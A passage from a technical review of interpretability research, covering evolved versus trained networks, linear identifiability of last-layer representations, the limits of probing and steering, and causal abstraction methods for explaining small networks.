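Braun and colleagues constructed their elephants deliberately, whereas Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that reached the same behaviour by different routes. Their material comes from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. Visitors chose the parents of the next generation from 15 pictures at a time, and the program randomly changed the parents'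 weights and occasionally added units or connections. Over many generations, people arrived at a skull, a butterfly and an apple without aiming for them.

These networks are unusually easy to inspect because their only inputs are pixel positions. A hidden unit's activations at every position therefore form a picture of everything the unit does.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same calculations. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two skulls look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network has no such symmetry in any of the 12 layers below its output. Its units show irregular, fine-grained patterns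 that combine into a skull only in the output.

Changing one weight at a time makes the difference clearer. In the evolved network, changing some weights opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes smear or break up the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled, because features that should be independent change together. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective generally leads to fractured entangled representations, including in large models.

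Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is as orderly as the evolved one, but along directions that don't line up with single units. The directions in which the activations vary most looked only slightly tidier than single units. When they changed whole groups of weights in random directions, the trained network's skull image still fell apart, while the evolved network's image remained a skull. These results make such order unlikely, though the researchers admit they could not check every possible set of directions.

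The choice of examples is a bigger limitation. The training error doesn't reward symmetry, because it counts each pixel separately and there is only one skull to learn. The evolved networks survived many rounds of random changes to their weights, and visitors would have dropped lines whose offspring turned into noise. Picbreeder may therefore have selected for a kind of robustness to weight changes, which favours task-specific representations in Braun and colleagues' theory. Kumar and colleagues put more emphasis on the order of discovery, since symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before the skull. They also point to earlier experiments in which evolution towards a fixed target picture produced larger networks than Picbreeder had needed. The difference may therefore not be due to gradient descent itself.

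Two later studies suggest that it isn't. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of the evolved networks, randomized most of the remaining weights and retrained them by gradient descent. The hidden units became partly symmetric. They got a similar result from a densely connected network by repeatedly removing units that closely resembled others in the same layer, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect, so which connections remain seems to matter. The results also depended on depth and were best at a particular number of layers for each picture.

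Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights that could change while an image-reading AI model still recognized the picture. The standard pruning methods scored 0.00 on all three pictures, so practically every change to a weight ruined the image. A test this severe can separate good networks from bad ones but reveals little about how the bad ones differ.

In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the skull study, changed the training objective but kept the wiring the same. They trained a second network to reconstruct the main network's hidden activations after compressing them through a layer of two or four units, and penalized the main network when the reconstruction was poor. Irregular patterns are hard to compress, so the penalty favours regular ones. With it, gradient descent found networks that drew the butterfly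 with visibly more symmetric hidden units. The method did not work from every random start, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

They then tried the penalty on a transformer learning division modulo 97. Such models usually memorize their training problems long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. The standard model needed a median of 98,000 training steps to solve new problems. Penalizing irregular hidden activations reduced this to 31,000 in the better of two versions. Penalizing irregular attention weights, which control how information moves between positions in the text, reduced it to 8,000.

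This is consistent with the proof that generalization doesn't determine the hidden representation. That proof compares finished networks, whereas the penalty changes which function training reaches and how soon. It is less clear that regularity explains the improvement. In the version that took 31,000 steps, a compressing network with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regular patterns, already reduced the number of steps to 41,000.

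### Are large models fractured?

For large language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on odd patterns of success and failure. Asked to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 correctly answered 9 in all three trials. For the same sum with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered 10 every time. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different procedures for stationery and for poultry. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but they argue that it could have covered more cases without using a unified procedure.

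The paper's own skull examples undermine this argument, because they show how little a network's behaviour reveals about its internal representation. A wrong answer does not prove that a representation is fractured, just as a correct one does not prove that it is unified. For example, a model with one general procedure for adding could still get the question about geese wrong by misreading it.

Studies that look inside models are better evidence, but their results are mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of Othello-GPT, the board-game model, that found many narrow rules instead of the general rules of the game. One rule applied only if a particular move had just been played and two particular squares were occupied. Sheppard and colleagues cite contrary work, which found that language models arrange the days of the week, colours and counts along smooth, regular shapes in activation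 space. They suggest that representations may be more unified for subjects with plenty of training data. Neither group measured fracture directly in a large model, and Sheppard and colleagues say the field needs better measures of it.

They also point out that a hidden layer may be hard to understand because it holds a jumble of special cases with no simpler description, or because it is well organized in a way that people don't recognize. Researchers who can't make sense of a layer tend to blame their tools instead. There is currently no reliable way to tell these explanations apart.

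### What behaviour does fix

Behaviour determines much more about a hidden layer when the output is a full set of probabilities and the layer is the last one before it. Most classifiers and language models calculate the probability of an output *y* for an input *x* as

$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

where *f*(*x*) now stands for the whole last hidden vector and *g*(*y*) for the weights leading to output *y*. In a language model, *y* is the next token, a word or part of a word. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models give the same probabilities, their last hidden vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map, provided the outputs are diverse enough. In other words, the last hidden layer is linearly identifiable.

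The proof is short. Let *f*′ and *g*′ belong to the second model. Dividing the probability of one output, *a*, by that of another, *b*, removes the sum below the line. Taking logarithms then gives

$$(g'(a)-g'(b))\cdot f'(x) = (g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x)$$

If the hidden vectors have only one number each, a single pair of outputs settles the matter. Suppose *g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*) is 2 in the first model and 4 in the second. An input with a hidden value of 3 in the first model must then have 1.5 in the second, and every other input's value halves as well. For vectors with *M* numbers, we need *M* such equations that don't repeat one another. Writing the differences as the columns of two matrices, *L* and *L*′, we get

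$$L'^{\top}f'(x) = L^{\top}f(x), \quad\text{so}\quad f'(x) = (L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}f(x)$$

The matrix in front of *f*(*x*) is the same for every input, which is what the theorem states.

Getting *M* independent differences takes at least *M* + 1 outputs. Language models usually meet this requirement, since they have tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions. The digit network has 50 hidden units and only ten outputs, so it doesn't meet the requirement.

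The theorem also requires the probabilities to match exactly, even for very unlikely outputs, and two separately trained networks never match that well. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that hidden vectors from separate training runs came closer to being linear transformations of each other with more data, larger networks and longer training. The theorem does not cover the earlier hidden layers, where the two skull networks differed so much.

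Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, dropped the requirement of diverse outputs and allowed the two models' hidden vectors to have different lengths. Then only the part of each hidden vector that affects the probabilities has to match, up to a linear map. If the digit network's outputs are turned into probabilities in this way, that part has at most nine dimensions. The rest of the 50-dimensional space can hold anything, including information about the image that does not affect the output.

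Marconato and colleagues used this result to explain why so many language models have the same linear properties. For example, when texts are followed by the question "Is the text written in English?", some models have a flat boundary between the hidden vectors that lead to "yes" and those that lead to "no". They prove that, under certain conditions, such a property holds either in every model with the same next-token probabilities or in none. Researchers who find the property in one model under those conditions have therefore learned something about the probabilities, not about how that particular network works.

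An invertible linear map preserves flat boundaries, but not angles or lengths. The matrix *Q* from the adding network is such a map, and it changed a dot product from 0 to 1. Linear identifiability therefore does not guarantee that methods that match networks by cosines, such as blind matching between pictures and words, will work. When these methods succeed, the networks must have more in common than the theorem guarantees.

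How much this matters depends on what counts as the same representation. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the popular idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space is a family of hypotheses that differ on this question. If only rotated and reflected copies count as the same, a right angle between the directions for two concepts is a real feature of the representation. If every invertible linear copy counts, the angle has no significance, because a map like *Q* can change it to almost any other angle.

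## What does it show when a feature can be decoded from activations?

Researchers have to find the directions for two concepts before they can compare them. They usually use a probe, the kind of small model that decoded the board from Othello-GPT's activations. A successful probe lets someone outside the network tell from its activations whether, say, a sentence is in the past tense. Showing that the network itself represents tense takes more evidence.

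### How to train a probe

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes a typical case. Researchers train a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then freeze its weights. They feed in new sentences, record the vector the network produces for each, and label each vector with the tense of the sentence's main verb. They then train a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the vector, and test it on sentences it was not trained on.

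The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and answers "past" if *s* is positive and "present" otherwise. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*. If *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0, the hidden vector (0.9, 0.2) has a score of 0.7, so the answer is "past". Units in the network's next layer also start from a weighted sum, so if a linear probe succeeds, a single unit there could pick up the feature too.

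A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Neural Networks and Denotation*, Allen (2021) trained a network to choose which chess piece to move, then trained "observer models" to read other facts about the board from its activations. One task was to classify whether White was ahead in material, and always answering "yes" would have been correct on 76% of the boards. A linear observer was correct on 77%, which Allen counts as high, and a more powerful observer on 81%.

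Even a probe that easily beats its baseline can support three different claims. The weakest, *presence*, is that the activations contain enough information to work out the feature. *Usability* adds that the information is in a form later layers can easily pick up. *Use* means that the network's output depends on that information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates how a representation forms from how the rest of the network uses it, and finds that researchers often confuse the two.

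### Presence is cheap

Processing an input cannot add information about it, so if someone can decode a feature from a late layer, a strong enough decoder could also get it from an earlier layer or from the input itself. According to *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), neuroscientists sometimes call this problem "decoding from the retina". The retina's activity could in principle reveal which object a person is looking at, but that doesn't mean the retina recognizes objects.

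A network could still lose information about its input. The two-unit network from the beginning of this report does, because its function *f* replaces negative sums with zero. The inputs (1, 2) and (0.5, 2.25) both produce the hidden vector (0, 2.5), so no decoder can tell them apart.

A language model's hidden vectors usually preserve all the information in the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different hidden vectors at the last position. The theorem covers standard transformers that use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

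The proof treats the distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because the model is built from real-analytic functions, a kind of smooth function, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. For example, if a model has a single weight *w*, and one prompt produces *w* while another produces *w*², the two outputs are equal only when *w* is exactly 0 or 1, and a random starting weight has zero probability of being either. For a real model, Nikolaou and colleagues therefore only have to find one setting of the weights at which the two prompts' vectors differ, and they construct one. They also prove that ordinary training steps do not move the weights into the set where the vectors coincide.

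They then compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of six language models and found no two with the same vector. They also wrote a program that recovers a prompt from one layer's hidden vectors. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first vector, then does the same for each later position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. The program needs the model's weights and the vector at every position. The last vector alone also determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovering the prompt as a problem with a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

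Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". But their theorem also makes a probe's success less impressive, because anything that follows from the prompt, such as whether it has a prime number of letters, is in principle decodable from the last hidden vector. The theorem also holds for a model with random weights, so decoding a feature doesn't show that the network has learned anything. In *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity* (2019), a linear classifier used the activity of simulated neurons with random connections to distinguish two kinds of stimulus with 83% accuracy.

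### Limiting the decoder

A strong enough probe may be able to find almost anything, so one remedy is to measure how much of its accuracy comes from its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always have tag 17, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorize each word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

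| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer.

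That explanation points to a weakness in the method, because memorizing a tag for each word is easy only if the vectors make the words easy to identify. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by replacing the trained model with a random one, which made control accuracy fall substantially. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still uses selectivity to measure decodability, but found negative values for two features of sentence structure that depend more on context than on the word itself. These values mean only that the random tags were easier to learn, not that the features are absent.

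Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead build the limit into the definition of information. Let *V* be the set of decoders that someone is allowed to use. The uncertainty about *Y* that remains after observing *X* is

$$H_V(Y|X) = \min_{f \in V} \; \text{average of } -\log_2 f(Y|X)$$

where *f*(*Y*|*X*) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct answer. The usable information is the amount by which *X* reduces this uncertainty. If *V* contains every possible decoder, the formula gives ordinary conditional entropy, which is what Lässig's *H*(*I*|*R*) measures. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in code. It contains full information about the enemy's plans, but almost none that a reader without the key can use.

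Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase through computation. Let *X* be two random bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and let *Y* be their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The two bits determine *Y*, so *X* contains one bit of information about it. But no weighted sum of the two bits separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The best a linear decoder can do is give each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. If a hidden layer copies the two bits and adds a third number, *x*₃, which is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, then *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₃ equals *Y* in all four cases, and the usable information for a linear decoder rises to one bit.

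This is a good description of what a network's layers do, and it explains why it is informative when a linear probe works on a late layer but not on the input. But someone still has to choose *V*. Linear decoders are a natural choice because they match what one unit in the next layer can read, but several later layers together can read much more.

### Decodable but unused

Even easily usable information may have no effect on the output. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes still decoded the tense of new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was about the same for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random word vectors, accuracy fell to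 61–64%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training.

In a simpler test, networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. The inserted letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still identify the strings containing it with well above chance accuracy. Smaller networks retained less information about it and did the task equally well.

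One way to test whether a network uses a feature is to change its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the representation and measures how much worse the model does on its main task. Steering instead adds a vector to the activations to strengthen a feature. If the network uses the direction that a probe finds, steering along it should change the output accordingly.

A feature that can be decoded from activations often can't be used to control the model's behavior. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. But steering along the direction that separated their average activations made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. The probe may partly have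 responded to how invented names look, although another detector could also separate obscure real things from well-known ones almost perfectly.

The direction between the averages was nearly perpendicular to one that promotes refusals (cosine −0.06). Galeone and colleagues caution that this means little, since unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In another task, a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting. The direction that best detects a behavior can therefore be useful for controlling it, but this isn't guaranteed. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports an experiment in steering a model faced with conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156, while the average of four probes scored 0.530.

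A probe can rely on any direction that separates its examples, including ones that barely affect the model's output. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) found that in four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the output was sensitive mainly to between 23 and 47 directions at a time, or about 1% of the dimensions, and that these directions changed with the context. When they restricted probes to the sensitive directions, the resulting "causal probes" improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lost only 3% in detection accuracy.

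A network may use a feature even if steering with it fails. Shafran and Geva found that the same vector can promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another, so adding one fixed vector everywhere is a crude test.

### Concepts as directions

Linear probes and steering are closely tied to the linear representation hypothesis, which treats features as directions in activation space. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "king" from the one for "queen" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman". The hypothesis is plausible because layers consist largely of weighted sums, which can easily read and change directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if linear decoders have to read them.

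Many studies support the idea that neural networks represent features linearly. Lee and colleagues list some that found linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places. One of their examples shows that a linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which feature researchers choose. In Othello-GPT, a board-game model, linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but they could tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move with 99% accuracy in a middle layer. A piece's colour can be worked out from whose it is and whose turn it is, but combining the two is an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute.

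There are also clear exceptions. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. A recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, stored the position of each item in nested layers like those of an onion.

Linear probes can identify every value of a feature without showing how those values are related. Suppose a network represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Monday's neighbours both have a first coordinate of 0.62, and the other days' are lower, so a probe that checks whether this number exceeds 0.8 identifies Monday perfectly. Similar probes work for the other six days. But no single direction represents "one day later". The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and adding it to Tuesday gives (0.25, 1.56), far from Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97).

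Such cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that *all* features are directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version, that *some* features are directions, is hardly testable, because anyone can dismiss an exception as not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should specify the model, layer, feature, data and permitted error, and whether it concerns how a representation forms or how the network uses it. This seems right, although it turns one hypothesis into a very long list of narrow ones. Specifying the layer also exposes a gap between theory and experiment, because the main proofs apply only to the last layer, while experimenters usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers.

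### Used but hard to find

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and miss something that a network uses. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, on six language models. For each task, Nadaf took the average difference between activations with and without worked examples in the prompt, and added it to the activations for a new word. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, this made the model do the task, even though applying the model's own output weights to earlier layers did not reveal the answer at any of them. A nonlinear probe found the answer in five of the ten cases. (A control task also exposed six false positives, in which probes for the colours of objects had merely exploited how common each colour was.)

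Nadaf concludes that the added vectors carry instructions for a computation, not its result. That would explain why a search for answers failed to find them. Nadaf counted both steering and decoding as successful above 10% accuracy, so the number of mismatches depends on a fairly arbitrary cutoff.

Probes are also limited to features that somebody has thought to look for. Methods without this limit usually look for the strongest signals in the activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that this can be misleading. They trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to produce two outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard one indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is XOR extended to four bits. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new data.

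The researchers measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature by predicting the activations from the feature and calculating the share of the variance this explained. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Changing the activations along either feature's direction flipped the corresponding output without changing the other, so the network used both features. Decodability would have been a poor guide to what training had added, because a linear probe could decode the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

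A weak signal can matter as much as a strong one because the next layer can amplify it. Suppose one hidden unit is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total variance. The output layer can still give both features equal influence on the output by making the second unit's weight three times as large.

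Principal component analysis, a common way to simplify activations, does not make this correction. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on, and researchers often keep only the first few. In one of the networks, activations plotted on the first two components formed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. With only these two components, the network still got the easy output right every time, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard output. Someone looking at the plot would probably conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

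Comparisons between networks have the same problem. In the two-unit example, inputs that differ only in the easy feature are 6 apart, while inputs that differ only in the hard one are 2 apart, so the easy feature dominates any table of distances. Lampinen and colleagues compared such tables across networks, much as Laakso and Cottrell did for colours. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even look less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks. Another possible reason for the convergence that Huh and colleagues reported is therefore that networks may be similar mainly in how they represent the easiest features. Lampinen and colleagues also consider a more optimistic explanation, that real constraints on learning lead networks to similar solutions.

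The bias arises partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The other reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For an XOR of two bits, one pair of hidden units could detect "at least one is 1" and "both are 1", while another pair could detect "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1".

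| Input | At least one, both | Only the first, only the second |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The XOR is the first number minus the second in the middle column, and the sum of the two numbers in the right-hand column. The middle column gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same pair of numbers, while the right-hand column does this for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each version loses a distinction that the other keeps, so neither can be computed from the other. If a network mixes such versions, the variance due to the hard feature is spread over several patterns. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted the variance explained by every pattern of the relevant inputs. This closed the gap when the network had learned the hard feature first, but left a large gap when it had learned both features together.

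The bias is common but not universal. It also appeared in transformers, and rarer features were represented more weakly than common ones. But in one experiment, a ResNet, a type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Combining dropout with a popular training method could also slightly favour the hard feature by the end of training.

Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should stop analysing representations. The easy features that these methods find do affect the output, and networks that look similar because they share an easy feature do share part of their computation. But the biases can prevent a complete understanding. Lampinen and colleagues mention homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, as an extreme case. Interventions alone don't solve the problem, because researchers usually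 choose what to change with the same biased tools. Giving every component equal weight doesn't solve it either, because many of the weak ones are just noise.

Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking which parts of the representation account for it. This works well in the small network, because accuracy on the hard output drops to chance when only two components remain, which shows that those two leave something out. For a large language model, nobody has a complete list of abilities to check.

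## Do interventions on activations single out one explanation?

Steering and editing can show that a network uses a particular feature. A full explanation of the network also describes how several features combine to produce the output. To test such an explanation, researchers copy part of the hidden state from one input into the processing of another and check whether the output changes as predicted.

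### Swapping part of a hidden state

Take a network that computes the XOR of two bits. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = f(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = f(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

where *f* replaces negative sums with zero. Its output is *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, and we count anything above 0.5 as a 1.

| Input | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

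One possible explanation is that the network implements an algorithm with two variables, *P* and *Q*. *P* is true when at least one input is 1, *Q* is true when both are, and the answer is 1 when *P* is true and *Q* is false. On this explanation, *h*₁ carries *P* and *h*₂ carries *Q*.

To test the part about *P*, we run the network on (0, 0), the base, and on (1, 1), the source. We then rerun the base with *h*₁ set to 2, its value from the source. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The hidden vector becomes (2, 0) and the output is 2, which counts as a 1. In the algorithm, the same swap makes *P* true and leaves *Q* false, so the answer is also 1. The agreement is informative because the network normally gives 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1).

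Interchange accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. Four inputs make 16 pairs for each variable. The outputs match on every pair for both *P* and *Q*, so the accuracy is 100%.

The test can also reject an algorithm. One correct algorithm for XOR checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers 1 if either is true. In this algorithm, copying the result of the first check from the input (1, 0) into (0, 0) changes the answer to 1, while copying it from (0, 1) changes nothing. But the network produces the same hidden vector for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so copying from either must have the same effect, which means the network doesn't use this algorithm.

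Setting units to zero is a cruder test and can be misleading. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in a small Qwen language model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the original 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. These neurons output nearly the same numbers for every question, so zeroing them had apparently removed a constant that the model relied on, not information about a particular city.

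In trained networks, a variable is rarely confined to one unit. Suppose two hidden units output *P* + *Q* and *P* − *Q*, where *P* and *Q* are each 1 if true and 0 if false. When both variables are true, the hidden vector is (2, 0), and changing either unit alone affects both variables. We can recover *P* as half the sum of the two units and *Q* as half their difference, which gives (1, 1). To make *P* false, we change this to (0, 1) and translate it back into the hidden vector (1, −1). A function that translates activations into an algorithm's variables is called an alignment map.

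An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some alignment map, interventions on the algorithm and the network have corresponding effects. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, assigns each variable a separate group of units.

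Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. A pair of diamonds matches a pair of smiley faces, for example, because the objects within each pair are identical. Psychologists would expect an algorithm that checks whether the objects in each pair are the same and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find groups of neurons that carried those two results, but after they rotated the hidden layer's coordinates, the algorithm fitted the network.

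### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

A perfect score would be more convincing if only one explanation could achieve it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was the case by listing the candidate explanations of networks small enough for an almost complete search. They tried two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs when everything else is removed, and then interpret each of its units as a logic gate such as AND or OR. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for an alignment map with perfect interchange accuracy.

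Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute XOR. It contained 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, or about 45,500 in all. For the other strategy, they tested only two algorithms by hand. Both fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 alignment maps.

They then repeated the search on many networks trained to compute simple logic gates. The number of explanations rose steeply with the width of the hidden layers:

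| Units per hidden layer | Circuit interpretations (median) | Perfect alignment maps (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment map, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network. Training the networks to a lower error did little to reduce the number of explanations.

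Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of competing explanations, up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network with more to do should have fewer spare units. It is unclear what this implies for large language models, which have far more tasks but also far more units.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its early layers were too big to search, but the last part, with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 units, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Joining any one of these to the complete early part gives a circuit for the whole network.

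These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. An appendix to the paper lists the results for one XOR network, and many of the network's 114,230 circuit interpretations differ only in cases that never occur. For example, one unit receives the signals "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". Whenever the second is true, so is the first. A unit that is active when either signal is true therefore behaves like one that copies the first signal, but "OR" and "copy" are listed as two interpretations. An interchange intervention could decide between them by creating the missing case, in which only the second signal is true.

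The search that used interventions found far fewer explanations of the same network. Of 56 ways to write XOR as a logical formula, only four fitted, with 12 alignment maps in total. These four are variations on one idea, since they all compute "at least one" and "both", or the opposites of these. Two of them add a redundant step. The remaining uncertainty was mostly about location, because either of two units could carry "at least one". In this example, at least, interventions came close to identifying the algorithm but not where the network carries it out.

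### Translations that contain the answer

Méloux and colleagues used simple alignment maps, which divide a unit's range of activations into a part that counts as 0 and a part that counts as 1. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the map to be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task.

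The first assumption is that the inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are. The second is that different inputs produce different vectors in every layer. Every layer must also have some vector that leads to each possible output. The network must be large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer. Finally, the network must solve the task. The XOR network above violates the second assumption, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same vector. Language models generally satisfy it, as Nikolaou and colleagues' proof suggests.

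The idea of the proof is easiest to see with another XOR network, whose two hidden units produce a different vector for each of the four inputs. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. The proposed algorithm copies the first bit into a variable *V* and then checks whether *V* differs from the second bit. We choose an alignment map that translates the hidden vector for input *n* into the pair (*n*, *n*), and read *V* from the first number. *V* is 0 if that number is 1 or 2, and 1 if it is 3 or 4.

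Now we copy the first number from input 3 into input 1, which gives the pair (3, 1). In the algorithm, *V* is 1 and the second bit is 0, so the answer is 1. No input produces the pair (3, 1), so the map can translate it back into any hidden vector we have not used yet. We choose one for which the rest of the network outputs 1. After we do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs, the interchange accuracy is 100%. But the map is now a lookup table, and we filled in 12 of its 16 entries by choosing hidden vectors that give the algorithm's answers.

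The general proof builds such a table layer by layer. There are always enough activation vectors to fill it, because the possible vectors are uncountable while the inputs and their combinations are countable.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find such maps by training. They used language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, but the result is stronger evidence for the same point, because the ability to do the task must have come from the map.

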